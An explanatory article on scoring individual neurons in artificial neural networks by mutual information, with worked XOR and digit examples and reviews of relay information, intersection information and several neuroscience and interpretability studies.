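# Using mutual information to identify which neurons in a neural network represent something

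## What are mutual information and a representational state?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a word for what the photograph shows, through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right, but it doesn't assign meanings to the neurons in the hidden layers, the ones between input and output. One way to look for such meanings after training is to use mutual information, a quantity from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. You measure how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces your uncertainty about the input or the output, and you treat the neurons with high scores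 as candidates for representing something.

*Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) studies a small network that reads images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the network has 784 inputs, followed by one hidden layer of 20 neurons and then 10 outputs. The designers assigned each output a digit, but they gave the hidden neurons no labels. A hidden neuron's position doesn't show what it represents either, because swapping two of these neurons along with their weights leaves the network's computation unchanged. Neuroscientists can scan a brain for regions that use more oxygen during a task, but that approach has no equivalent here because an artificial neuron does the same arithmetic whether or not it contributes anything.

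You can run the 60,000 training images through the network and record the third neuron's activation for each one. This gives a column of 60,000 numbers, in which some values appear more often than others. If you then pick an image at random, the activation is a random variable, meaning a quantity that takes different values with different probabilities. The same image always produces the same activation, so all the variation comes from the choice of image. The digit in the image and the network's answer are also random variables. Because it is hard to compute what a neuron stands for, the methods in this family all start by computing how closely two columns of data are related instead.

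### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. For a variable X with values x,

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1 / p(x))

where p(x) is the probability of each value and the sum runs over all of them. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81, and a coin with two heads has none. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest reading the figure as the average number of yes/no questions you need to find out the value. For ten equally common digits it is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

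Write H(X|Y) for the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once you know Y. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The second form compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. If the variables are independent, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both 0.

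Timme and Lapish illustrate this with a pair of linked coins, which land in each combination with these probabilities:

| | Coin 1 heads | Coin 1 tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin 2 heads** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Coin 2 tails** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each coin is fair on its own, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. But if coin 2 shows heads, coin 1 shows heads with probability 0.8. The uncertainty left about coin 1 is 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2), which is 0.72 bits (Timme and Lapish print 0.73). The mutual information is the difference, 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

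The same arithmetic applies if coin 1 is "the digit is even" and coin 2 is "the neuron's activation is above some threshold". Somebody who sees only the neuron can guess whether the digit is even with 80% accuracy, against 50% for blind guessing, but the neuron provides only a little over a quarter of the one bit needed to know for certain. Published scores that look tiny in bits can therefore correspond to accuracy well above chance.

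Mutual information is symmetric. Knowing a neuron's activation reduces your uncertainty about the digit as much as knowing the digit reduces your uncertainty about the activation, so mutual information can't show which causes the other. It can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a neuron with two possible values can share at most 1 bit with the digit. It also doesn't depend on how the values are labeled, so flipping the sign of every activation leaves it unchanged. This allows it to detect relationships that ordinary correlation misses. In three data sets that Timme and Lapish simulated, mutual information detected all three relationships, while the correlation coefficient detected only the linear one. However, mutual information measures the strength of a relationship, not its form. If two biological neurons share 0.05 bits, you can't tell from that value whether one excites or inhibits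 the other.

With more than one neuron in play, a third variable comes in. Conditional mutual information is what X and Y share once you already know Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Conditioning on a third variable can lower or raise mutual information, as two more of Timme and Lapish's coin examples show. In the first, three fair coins always land alike. Any two of them share 1 bit, but once you have seen the third, they share nothing further. If the first coin stands for a property of the image and the other two for neurons, you can learn the property fully from either neuron, and the other then adds nothing, which is called redundancy. In the second example, two coins are fair and independent, and a third shows heads if at least one of them does and tails otherwise. The first two share 0 bits, but given the third, they share 0.19, since if the third shows heads and the first shows tails,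 the second must be heads. Likewise, a neuron can look uninformative alone but be informative when read alongside another, which is called synergy.

### What a layer must carry

One theorem connects all this to the layout of a network. If X influences Z only by way of Y, then

I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z)

This is the data processing inequality, and it amounts to saying that no amount of processing can add information about the source. In a network where every path from input to output runs through the hidden layer, the input, the hidden layer and the output form exactly such a chain. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, write it out for a network with hidden layers T₁ to Tₖ and output Ŷ:

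H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Tₖ) ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

The same ordering holds for information about the correct label, which can only stay the same or decrease from one layer to the next. If a network classifies all ten digits without error, its output contains 3.32 bits of information about the digit, so its hidden layer must contain at least that much. If each hidden neuron could take only two values, three neurons would be too few and four could be enough.

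The inequality doesn't determine how a layer distributes information about the digit among its neurons. In the 20-neuron network, it would hold whether four neurons carried all the information and the other sixteen carried none, or every neuron carried a little. Scoring neurons one at a time is an attempt to find out which is the case.

### Neurons and their states

A neuron is a variable, and its states are its possible activations, or the few bins into which an analyst sorts them. A representational state is one of these states, taken to stand for something. For example, activation above a threshold might stand for "even" and activation below it for "odd". Saying that the neuron represents evenness is then shorthand for saying that its states stand for "even" and "odd".

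Mutual information describes a variable as a whole, since it averages over all the variable's states. One state of a neuron may indicate an even digit with near certainty while another leaves it very uncertain whether the digit is even or odd, and the score combines the two. To find out which state goes with which property, you have to look at the table of probabilities used to calculate the score.

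Researchers differ on what it takes for a state to "stand for" something. In *Representational capacity of a set of independent neurons*, Samengo and Treves (2001) require only an association between a pattern of neural activity and something outside. By that definition, any mutual information above zero is representation of a sort. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) argue that "not all internal states are representations", and count only information about the environment that goes beyond what the system's sensors currently hold. I think it is safest to treat a high mutual information score as a reason to suspect that a neuron represents something, and to test that suspicion by other means.

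The usual follow-up is a knockout, which many papers call an ablation. It involves disabling the neuron and running the data again to see what the network can no longer do. How to disable a neuron is less obvious than how to disable a gene, and Hintze and Adami consider several options. If you replace the activation with a random number, the noise travels into the next layer, so the neuron is still active. If you fix it at 1.0, the result depends on the values the neuron took before. A neuron that was always at 1.0 will seem to have no function, whereas fixing the same neuron at −1.0 might severely disrupt the output. They choose 0.0, which has the same effect as cutting all the neuron's connections, but acknowledge that this can also have unwanted consequences. For example, a neuron that is always at 1.0 has zero entropy, so it shares no information with anything, but it adds a constant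 to every neuron it feeds. Setting it to zero removes that constant, so the knockout may show damage even though the neuron's information score is zero.

### From single cells to whole layers

The practice of scoring neurons by mutual information comes from biology. *Information Theory and Cognition* (Sayood, 2018) describes the stimulus as the input, the biological neuron as the channel and the neuron's response as the output. Much of the work it reviews estimates how much information a single neuron could carry. The estimates range from 3 to about 4,000 bits per second, depending on the type of cell and on whether the information lies in how often the cell fires or in the exact timing.

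Other researchers asked what a cell's responses reveal about a set of stimuli, which is closer to the question about artificial neurons. *Temporal encoding of two-dimensional patterns by single units* (Optican and Richmond, 1987) applied information theory to single cells in the primate inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. In a later study of the same region, *Information Accumulation over Time in Monkey Inferior Temporal Cortex Neurons* (2017), Kuboki, Sugase-Miyamoto and colleagues showed two monkeys eight black-and-white patterns and analysed the responses of 13 cells. With eight patterns, a cell could carry at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of information about which one was shown. The monkeys responded about 220 milliseconds after the average information per cell had reached 0.084 bits, less than 3% of the maximum, and the researchers concluded that one cell's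 information was not enough to explain the behaviour.

Low scores don't always mean vague cells, though. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a "single neuron doctrine", on which cells at the higher levels of perception fire rarely and each stands for something very specific, such as one's grandmother. Samengo and Treves worked out what an ideal cell of this kind would score. With p equally common stimuli, of which the cell responds to exactly one, it is

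(1/p) log₂ p + ((p − 1)/p) log₂ (p / (p − 1))

For ten stimuli, the mutual information is 0.47 bits out of a possible 3.32. It is this low even though the cell detects its stimulus perfectly, because the cell is silent most of the time and its silence rules out only that one stimulus.

In 2010, *Measuring representation*, by Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, proposed an information-based measure of representation in artificial neural networks. Their 2012 paper applied it to 16-node networks that a genetic algorithm had evolved over 10,000 generations to steer a simulated agent that catches small falling blocks and dodges large ones. They described the agent's world with four yes/no properties, including whether the block was large and whether it was moving left, and measured how many bits of information each node held about each property. In the network they examined most closely, some nodes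 held information mainly about one property, and others held information about several.

Work on deep networks then shifted to whole layers. In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed describing each layer by two numbers, its mutual information with the input and its mutual information with the correct label. Two years later, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked these numbers during training, treating each layer as a single variable. They considered interpreting any single neuron "practically meaningless" because many different settings of the weights perform about equally well. Hintze and Adami nevertheless returned to individual neurons and small groups of them in 2023.

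No single paper defines the method. Hintze and Adami's introduction lists transfer entropy (information passing from one node to the next over time), predictive information (how much outputs depend on inputs or hidden states) and several other measures, all built from the same entropies. Even with plain mutual information, the analyst must choose a target variable to score the neuron against: the raw input, a named property of it, the correct label or the network's own output. A neuron that tracks the network's output even when that output is wrong will score higher against the output than against the label, so two papers can correctly give the same neuron different scores.

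## How is a single neuron scored against the input and the output?

Scoring a neuron requires a trained network, a set of inputs and a lot of counting. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) sets out the calculation for networks that classify images. Other researchers follow much the same steps but change the details.

1. Run a set of inputs through the trained network without changing its weights. They should resemble the training data, because a neuron's scores depend on which inputs turn up and how often. Amjad and colleagues use labeled images that they kept out of training.
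2. Record every neuron's activation for every input. This gives one column of numbers per neuron.
3. Sort each column into bins. Activations are continuous, so two of them are rarely identical, and you can't count how often something happens if it only ever happens once. Amjad and colleagues use just two bins. Many of their neurons output zero whenever the weighted sum is negative (a rule known as ReLU), so they put the boundary at 0, and the bins amount to "off" and "on".
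4. Choose the target variables. On the input side, this can be the raw input or a named property of it. On the output side, it is the network's answer, usually the class whose output neuron has the highest activation.
5. For each neuron and each target, count how often each bin occurs together with each value of the target, then divide by the number of inputs. The result is a joint table of probabilities, like the one for the linked coins.
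6. Compute the mutual information from each table. If T is the neuron's binned activation, S a property of the input and Ŷ the network's answer, the two scores are I(T;S) and I(T;Ŷ).
7. Rank the neurons by score. Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing scores across layers, because typical values differ greatly from one layer to the next.
8. Name what each high-scoring neuron represents, by going back to the joint table and checking which bin goes with which value of the target.

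The computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so scoring every neuron in a small network takes little of it. But the choice of bins can distort the scores, and so can having too few inputs.

Scoring a neuron against the correct label measures how useful it could be for the task, while scoring it against the network's answer measures how closely its activity is related to what the network actually does. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), for example, scored neurons in deep spiking networks. These neurons either fire or stay silent, so their activity already falls into two bins. The paper used the correct labels as the target, so its scores measure how useful the neurons could be for the task.

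### Two neurons in an XOR network

A network that computes XOR is small enough to show every step. XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can't compute XOR from the inputs, so the network needs a hidden layer, and two hidden neurons are enough. The OR neuron adds the inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is above 0.5. The AND neuron does the same with a threshold of 1.5. The output neuron subtracts the AND neuron's activation from the OR neuron's and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

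| Inputs | OR neuron | AND neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four inputs are equally likely, the input has an entropy of 2 bits and the output has an entropy of 1 bit. The OR neuron is at 0 for one input in four and at 1 for the other three, so its entropy is

¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) = 0.811 bits

Knowing the input leaves no uncertainty about the neuron's state, so the neuron's mutual information with the input is 0.811 − 0 = 0.811 bits.

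For the score against the output, count how the neuron and the output occur together:

| | Output 0 | Output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **OR neuron at 0** | 1/4 | 0 |
| **OR neuron at 1** | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If the neuron is at 0, the output must be 0. If it is at 1, the output is 1 two times in three, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The neuron is at 1 three-quarters of the time, so the average uncertainty left is 0.689 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits.

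The AND neuron gets exactly the same scores. Its rare state is 1 instead of 0, but mutual information ignores how the states are labeled. So the two neurons tie on both counts, although they compute different things, and no ranking by these scores could tell them apart. Adding some named properties of the input as targets separates them:

| Target variable | OR neuron (bits) | AND neuron (bits) |
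|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| First input is 1 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| At least one input is 1 | 0.811 | 0.123 |
| Both inputs are 1 | 0.123 | 0.811 |
| Network's output | 0.311 | 0.311 |

This network never makes a mistake, so its output always matches the correct label. If you cut the connection from the AND neuron to the output, the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. The OR and AND neurons' scores against the label both stay at 0.311 bits. The OR neuron's score against the output rises to 0.811 bits, because the output now always equals that neuron's value, while the AND neuron's score against the output falls to 0.123 bits.

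That last figure is not zero, even though the AND neuron is no longer connected to the output. The two still share information because they depend on the same inputs. A neuron can therefore have a nonzero score against the output without affecting it.

### What the score against the raw input measures

The OR neuron's information about the input came out equal to its entropy, and this holds for any neuron in a deterministic network, meaning one that always produces the same activations from the same input. In general,

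I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

where X is the full input. If the input fixes the activation, it also fixes the bin, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) = H(T). The score falls below the entropy only if the network adds random noise as it runs.

For this reason, the score against the raw input reveals little about what a neuron represents. Suppose a hidden neuron in a digit-reading network has its activations split into two bins at the median, so that half the images fall in each. Its information about the input is then 1 bit whatever it computes, whether it separates images with a lot of ink from images with little or splits them by some useless, scrambled function of the pixels. Neurons in an untrained network with random weights would score just as well. With ten equally full bins instead of two, all these scores would rise to 3.32 bits, even though the neurons were the same.

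The score measures how much the neuron varies. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022) uses each neuron's entropy for this purpose, to measure how diverse its activations are. Amjad and colleagues point out that a neuron with low entropy can't carry much information about the class, because it hardly varies. But high entropy doesn't show that a neuron is important, because the neuron may follow a feature that varies a lot between images but is irrelevant to classifying them.

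The score against the output doesn't simplify in the same way, because the output usually doesn't determine the neuron's state as the input does. Different hidden states can lead to the same answer.

To find out what a neuron represents on the input side, you need a named property and a way to tell what counts as a high score for it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, divide the mutual information between the neuron and the property by one of two entropies. Dividing by the property's entropy gives what they call sensitivity, the share of the uncertainty about the property that is removed by knowing the neuron's activity. Dividing by the neuron's own entropy gives specificity, the share of the neuron's variation that the property accounts for. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

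Barlow's ideal cell shows why it helps to have both sensitivity and specificity. If it turns on for every 4 and for nothing else, it carries 0.47 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the digit, so its sensitivity to the digit is only 0.14. Its specificity is 1 because only the digit changes its state. For the narrower property "the digit is a 4", both values are 1, which is a good reason to say the cell represents that property instead.

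Choosing the properties is harder than computing the scores. You can only score a neuron against properties you have thought of, and a neuron that tracks something else may still score above zero on one of them. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, red apples are more likely to be ripe than green ones, so a neural response to colour carries information about ripeness, and a researcher who never considers colour will name the wrong property.

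The same thing can happen with digits. Assume that every 0, 6, 8 and 9 contains a closed loop and that the other digits don't. Three of the five even digits have loops, but only one of the five odd ones does. A neuron that detects loops perfectly would therefore share 0.12 bits with the property "even", although it has nothing to do with arithmetic. Conditional mutual information corrects for this. Once you know whether the image has a loop, the neuron provides no further information about whether the digit is even, so you can rule out "even" as the property it represents.

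You can also look for a name without starting from a list. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) does this by averaging all the images that activate a hidden neuron, and separately all those that leave it inactive, then inspecting the two averages. This doesn't use mutual information, but it can suggest a property nobody had thought of, which you can then score in the usual way. The average may be a blur if the neuron responds to several unrelated shapes.

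Mutual information doesn't always improve on simpler measures. *Convergent Learning* (2015) tested whether separately trained networks develop the same neurons, using the neurons of one network as targets for the neurons of another. It matched them first by correlation and then by mutual information. The results were qualitatively the same, and in the first layer seven of the eight best-matched pairs didn't change. Correlation seems good enough when both variables are activations that rise and fall together. It is less useful for a target like "which digit", whose values have no meaningful order.

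### Comparing neurons with physicists' variables

Particle physics has an unusually good supply of named properties, because physicists have spent years inventing formulas to pick out rare events. Roxlo and Reece (2018) took advantage of this in *Opening the black box of neural nets*. They trained networks to recognise which simulated particle collisions produce stops, hypothetical heavier partners of the top quark. The hard part is separating these from ordinary collisions, most of which produce top quarks.

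Each network had 19 inputs describing the directions and momenta of the particles in a collision, 11 hidden layers that shrank from 128 neurons to 2, and one output neuron. For the simplest case, in which the stop is very heavy, the training data held about 2 million collisions with stops and 8 million without. Physicists already had a formula for this case, called the "stransverse mass" or m_T2. It combines the momenta of two visible particles with the missing momentum, which invisible particles must have carried away. In ordinary collisions, m_T2 should stay below a known limit, so a value above the limit suggests something new was produced.

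Roxlo and Reece wanted to know whether the network had discovered m_T2 for itself. They scored hidden neurons using mutual information divided by √(H(X)H(Y)), which is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 for two variables that determine each other. From the second, third and fifth hidden layers, they took the neuron that ranked highest on a separate measure of importance, and compared it with m_T2, with the missing momentum alone and with the network's own output neuron:

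| Hidden layer of the neuron | m_T2 | Missing momentum | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The neurons in layers 2 and 3 are closer to m_T2 than to the output, while the one in layer 5 is closer to the output. Roxlo and Reece concluded that the network had learned something similar to m_T2 by its second hidden layer, and something different and perhaps more effective by its fifth. The network as a whole scored slightly higher than a simple cut-off on m_T2 (1.72 versus 1.56) on a measure of how convincingly each could reveal stops in real data.

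They then generated artificial collisions that strongly activated the neuron from layer 2, and found that it responded to a large missing momentum combined with two energetic visible particles pointing away from it. A plain weighted sum of five inputs reproduced the neuron's behaviour fairly well. The formula for m_T2 is much more complicated, since it involves searching through every way of splitting the missing momentum between two invisible particles. So the neuron was computing a simpler quantity that tends to be high in the same collisions as m_T2, rather than m_T2 itself. This is the apple problem again, and the mutual information score alone would not have revealed it.

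The study covers only a few neurons, and 0.31 is far below 1. The study is still a good example of how to use the scores, because Roxlo and Reece treated a high score as a clue about where to look and then checked the neuron in another way.

### Information about one digit at a time

A single score for "the digit" doesn't tell you which digit a neuron responds to. Eguchi, Horii and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Reveal the Formation of Shared Representations*, dealt with this by using a measure from neuroscience that fixes one value at a time. For a class s, such as the digit 4, it is

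I(s;T) = Σ p(t|s) log₂ [ p(t|s) / p(t) ]

where t runs over the neuron's bins. It compares how the neuron behaves for that class with how it behaves in general. If the class makes no difference to the neuron, the result is zero.

Their worked example has a neuron responding to four handwritten letters, each shown 100 times, with its activations sorted into three bins:

| Letter | Low | Middle | High |
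|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 17 | 80 |
| B | 68 | 31 | 1 |
| C | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| D | 65 | 12 | 23 |
| All | 209 | 85 | 106 |

The neuron is in the high bin for 80% of the As but only 26.5% of the time overall (106 of 400). That bin contributes 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.265), or 1.275 bits. The other two bins are less common for A than overall, so their contributions are negative, −0.055 and −0.124 bits. The total for A is 1.097 bits. The totals for B, C and D are 0.380, 0.336 and 0.059.

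The neuron has information about B and C even though it almost never responds strongly to either. A low activation makes A unlikely, which makes each of the other classes more likely. Because a low activation can give information about a class, the table is needed to tell whether the neuron detects that class.

Since the letters are equally common, the average of the four values, 0.47 bits, is the ordinary mutual information between the neuron and the letter. Barlow's ideal cell also averages 0.47 bits over ten digits, but it carries the full 3.32 bits about its preferred digit and 0.15 bits about each of the others. To pick out such neurons despite their low average, Amjad and colleagues compute the same quantity for each class and score each neuron by its highest value.

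Eguchi and colleagues used the measure to study whether a network trained on images and sounds of digits would develop neurons for the digits themselves. Their network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer. The inputs were MNIST images and recordings of two people saying the digits. A third of the 15,000 training examples contained both, a third only the image and a third only the sound, but the network always had to reconstruct both. It was trained without digit labels, so any neuron that tracked a digit had learned to do so from the images and sounds alone.

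After training, Eguchi and colleagues sorted each hidden neuron's activations into 10 bins and calculated its information about each digit, once using only images and once using only sounds. They counted a neuron as selective for a digit if it had more than 0.96 bits from images or 0.94 bits from sounds. This divided the selective neurons into four types: visual only, auditory only, selective for different digits in the two senses, and selective for at least one digit in both. One visual neuron had 3.006 bits about the digit 1, close to the maximum. Another neuron responded to images of a 1 and to the sound of "six". A third responded to both images and sounds of 0, the type the researchers regarded as a shared representation.

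As a control, Eguchi and colleagues trained the same network on mismatched pairs, such as an image of a 3 with the sound of "seven". Very few shared neurons appeared, significantly fewer than with matching pairs. With matching pairs, deeper networks did better than shallow ones. They also trained a classifier on the network's hidden activations using only one of the senses, then tested it on the other. The classifier worked only if the original network had learned from matching pairs. The information about digits in that network was therefore in a form that another network could use.

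The two thresholds are the 80th percentiles of the scores in one layer of the network trained on matching pairs, so about a fifth of that layer's scores had to pass. "Selective" here means more informative than most. The control and the classifier test are therefore better evidence than the number of shared neurons alone.

### Does a neuron stand for an input or a response?

If the input score uses the raw input, we can't decide whether a neuron represents the input or the output by checking which it shares more information with. The input score then equals the neuron's entropy, which no other score can exceed, so the output score can never be higher.

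The comparison makes more sense with a named property. Suppose a network reads a digit and answers "even" or "odd" without ever making a mistake, and all ten digits are equally common. One hidden neuron turns on only for a 4, and another turns on for any even digit:

| | Neuron for "4" (bits) | Neuron for "even" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the digit | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Information about the network's answer | 0.11 | 1.00 |
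| Information about the digit, given the answer | 0.36 | 0 |

The neuron for "4" carries a lot of information about the digit and little about the answer. It can still help you work out the digit even when you already know the answer, as you would expect from a neuron that represents something in the input. The neuron for "even" adds no information about the digit once you know the answer, which is what you would expect from a neuron that represents a response.

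But "even" is also a property of the digit. In a network that makes no mistakes, a neuron that recognises even digits and a neuron that prepares the answer "even" would have identical columns of activations, so no score computed from those columns could distinguish them. You need cases where the property and the answer differ, and the network's mistakes are one source of these. If the network classifies a badly written 4 as odd, you can check whether the neuron's activation matches the digit or the answer. With enough such mistakes in the data, a neuron that represents the answer should score higher against the network's answer than against the correct label. The OR neuron in the damaged XOR network does, scoring 0.811 bits against the network's answer and 0.311 bits against the correct label. An accurate network makes few mistakes, though, so there may be too little data to tell.

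Roxlo and Reece's three neurons suggest that the balance shifts gradually with depth, from m_T2 in the second hidden layer towards the output in the fifth. Three neurons from one network are weak evidence, but the idea that early neurons are about the input and late ones about the output is intuitive, and Joshua Clancy has tried to turn it into a theory.

### The signifier divide

Clancy argues that any trained network without loops has a point, which he calls the signifier divide, before which its internal states are best described in terms of the input and after which they are best described in terms of the output. He places states that are useful to the network for recognising something on the input side, and states that are useful for what they bring about on the output side. A few states in between connect the two sides.

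His main argument is that networks benefit from reusing behaviour. Many different situations call for running, and learning a separate way to run for each would be wasteful. If twenty unrelated situations all activate the same neuron, and that neuron makes the network's simulated body run, it is much simpler to call it the neuron for "run" than a detector for those twenty situations. Near the input, however, an edge detector is much simpler to describe by what it detects than by its eventual effects on the output.

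Where the divide falls depends on the task. An image classifier's output is a description of the image, so Clancy thinks such a network has hardly any response side. A network that generates pictures from random noise has hardly any recognition side, because its input doesn't mean anything. He also expects the divide to be blurred in most networks, with one kind of state changing gradually into the other.

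Clancy doubts that the neuron is the right unit to score. He instead uses the "inout", which can be any set of weights that turns some inputs into an output, from part of a neuron to the entire network. He gives the example of a neuron in an image network that responds both to cars and to the legs of cats. Later neurons can distinguish the two because, when the image shows a cat, other neurons respond to its face and tail. But scoring the neuron against only "car" or only "cat legs" treats its responses to the other as noise.

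Clancy's proposal is untested. He presents it as a series of deductions, reports no measurements and says the software needed to make them doesn't exist yet. Among other things, he predicts that neurons which respond only to a particular combination of inputs should be more common before the divide than after it, but checking this would require finding the divide first.

By the data processing inequality, a layer can't have more information about the input than the layer before it. In a deterministic network, every layer has all the information there is about the output, because every layer determines the final answer. So neither of the patterns Clancy proposes can be true of whole layers. He suggests that states gain information about the input as you go deeper into the network, up to the divide, and lose it afterwards. He expects a mirror image for the output, with information about it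 increasing as you work backwards from the end of the network to the divide.

For single neurons the picture is different, as the XOR network shows:

| | Inputs | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, about the raw input | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Whole layer, about whether the inputs differ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Best single neuron, about whether the inputs differ | 0 bits | 0.311 bits | 1 bit |

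Neither input alone carries any information about whether the two differ. Each hidden neuron carries a little, and the output neuron carries all of it. The information was present from the start, but only in the combination of the two inputs (a case of synergy), and the network's processing gathered it into one neuron. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which prevents a neuron from carrying more information than all the neurons that feed into it together, but allows it to carry more than any one of them.

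Amjad and colleagues found the same pattern in 50 networks trained on MNIST from different random starting weights, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Individual neurons in deeper layers generally had more information about the correct label. The result also held for pictures of clothing, but was much weaker for small colour photographs. A whole layer can't have more information about the label than the layer before it, so Amjad and colleagues suggest that deeper neurons overlap more in the information they carry. The two hidden neurons in the XOR network together have more information about the answer than the sum of their separate scores, so overlap isn't the only possible reason. In *Rare Events, Real Signals*, the link between a neuron's information about the class and its number of strong connections was clearest between the last two layers. The researchers took this as a sign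 that deeper layers concentrate information about the class in a well-connected minority of neurons.

Clancy's first claim can therefore still be true if it is about single neurons and named properties. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out the divide either, because he defines it by which description is simpler, and simplicity isn't measured in bits. But both studies used classifiers, where he expects almost no response side, so they can't show whether the information in single neurons falls again beyond a divide.

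## Which neurons carry the information that links input to output?

Mutual information measures only how much information two variables share, so a neuron can score high against both the output and a property of the input without linking them. The information it shares with the input may not be the information it shares with the output. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (Pica, Piasini et al., 2017) lists four ways in which a brain signal can fail to pass information about a stimulus on to an animal's choice. In the least obvious one, the stimulus, the signal and the choice all share information with each other, but each pair shares different information.

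The same thing can happen in an artificial network. Imagine one that watches blocks, each of which is large or small, bright or dark, and moving left or right, with all eight combinations equally common. The network has to report the block's brightness and direction. One hidden neuron has four possible activations, which between them indicate the size and the direction. A second hidden neuron indicates the brightness. Now take the block's appearance, meaning its size and brightness together, as the target variable for the first neuron:

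| Pair of variables | What they share | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron and appearance | Size | 1 |
| First neuron and output | Direction | 1 |
| Appearance and output | Brightness | 1 |

The neuron has information about both the appearance and the output, and the appearance affects the output, but no information about the appearance reaches the output through this neuron. The neuron's information about the appearance is the size, which the network never outputs. Information about the brightness reaches the output through the second neuron.

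Pica and colleagues developed a measure called intersection information to detect such cases. It builds on partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two variables have about a third into a redundant part, a synergistic part and a part unique to each. They calculate the redundant information that the stimulus and the signal have about the choice, and the redundant information that the signal and the choice have about the stimulus, then take the smaller figure. They need both because two variables can have redundant information about a third even if they are unrelated to each other. Intersection information can't exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables, and it is zero for the first neuron in the block network.

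The measure was tested on recordings from 299 cells in a touch-processing area of the rat's brain, made while rats told textures apart with their whiskers. The rats were right about 77% of the time, so they made enough mistakes to separate information about the texture from information about the choice. The exact timing of a cell's spikes carried about as much information about the texture as its firing rate did, 0.009 bits compared with 0.0085. But the intersection information, which is the part of the texture information that also informed the rats' choices, was 0.007 bits for timing and only 0.003 for rate. So most of the texture information in the timing informed the choices, compared with less than half of that in the rate.

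### The formula for relay information

Relay information, which Hintze and Adami introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to groups of neurons in an artificial network. It starts from the information that three variables share. For a property of the input S, the network's answer Ŷ and a set of neurons T, this is the amount by which knowing T reduces what S and Ŷ share:

I(S;Ŷ;T) = I(S;Ŷ) − I(S;Ŷ|T)

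Hintze and Adami divide the hidden layer into the neurons they want to score, T_R, and all the remaining neurons, T₀. The relay information is the three-way quantity for T_R, given the state of T₀:

I_R = I(S;Ŷ;T_R|T₀) = I(S;Ŷ|T₀) − I(S;Ŷ|T₀,T_R)

The method conditions on the remaining neurons because a neuron might copy a relay neuron's state without passing anything on. The copy would share information with both the input and the output, so without this conditioning it would look like a relay too.

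The formula becomes simpler in a network where everything the output neurons receive comes from one hidden layer. Once you know the activations of the entire layer, you know the answer for certain, so the answer has no uncertainty left to share with anything. The second term is therefore zero:

I_R = I(S;Ŷ|T₀)

The relay information of a set of neurons is the information the input and output still share once you know all the other neurons, so the neurons in the set no longer appear in the formula. In the block network, the second neuron relays 1 bit about the appearance. The first relays 0 bits because the second already accounts for the brightness.

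If the target is the raw input X, you can simplify further. The raw input fixes the state of the remaining neurons, so whatever they reveal about the answer is part of what the input reveals about it, and

I_R = I(X;Ŷ) − I(T₀;Ŷ)

This is the total minus what the remaining neurons can tell you about the answer without any help from the set.

Both shortcuts assume that you know the exact activations, so they can fail when you bin the activations. Suppose a layer has a single neuron whose activation is 1, 2, 3 or 4, equally often, and the network answers "yes" only at 4. The answer has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and all of it comes through this neuron. But if you sort the activations into two bins, 1–2 and 3–4, you can't tell from the upper bin whether the answer is yes or no. An average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty remains, so the full formula gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of relay information,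 less than half the true amount.

### Relay information in the XOR network

In the XOR network, the relay information of the OR neuron is the information that the raw input and the output share given the AND neuron's value. By the formula for the raw input, this is the total of 1 bit minus the 0.311 bits that the AND neuron shares with the output, or 0.689 bits. The AND neuron also relays 0.689 bits, because the OR neuron shares the same amount with the output.

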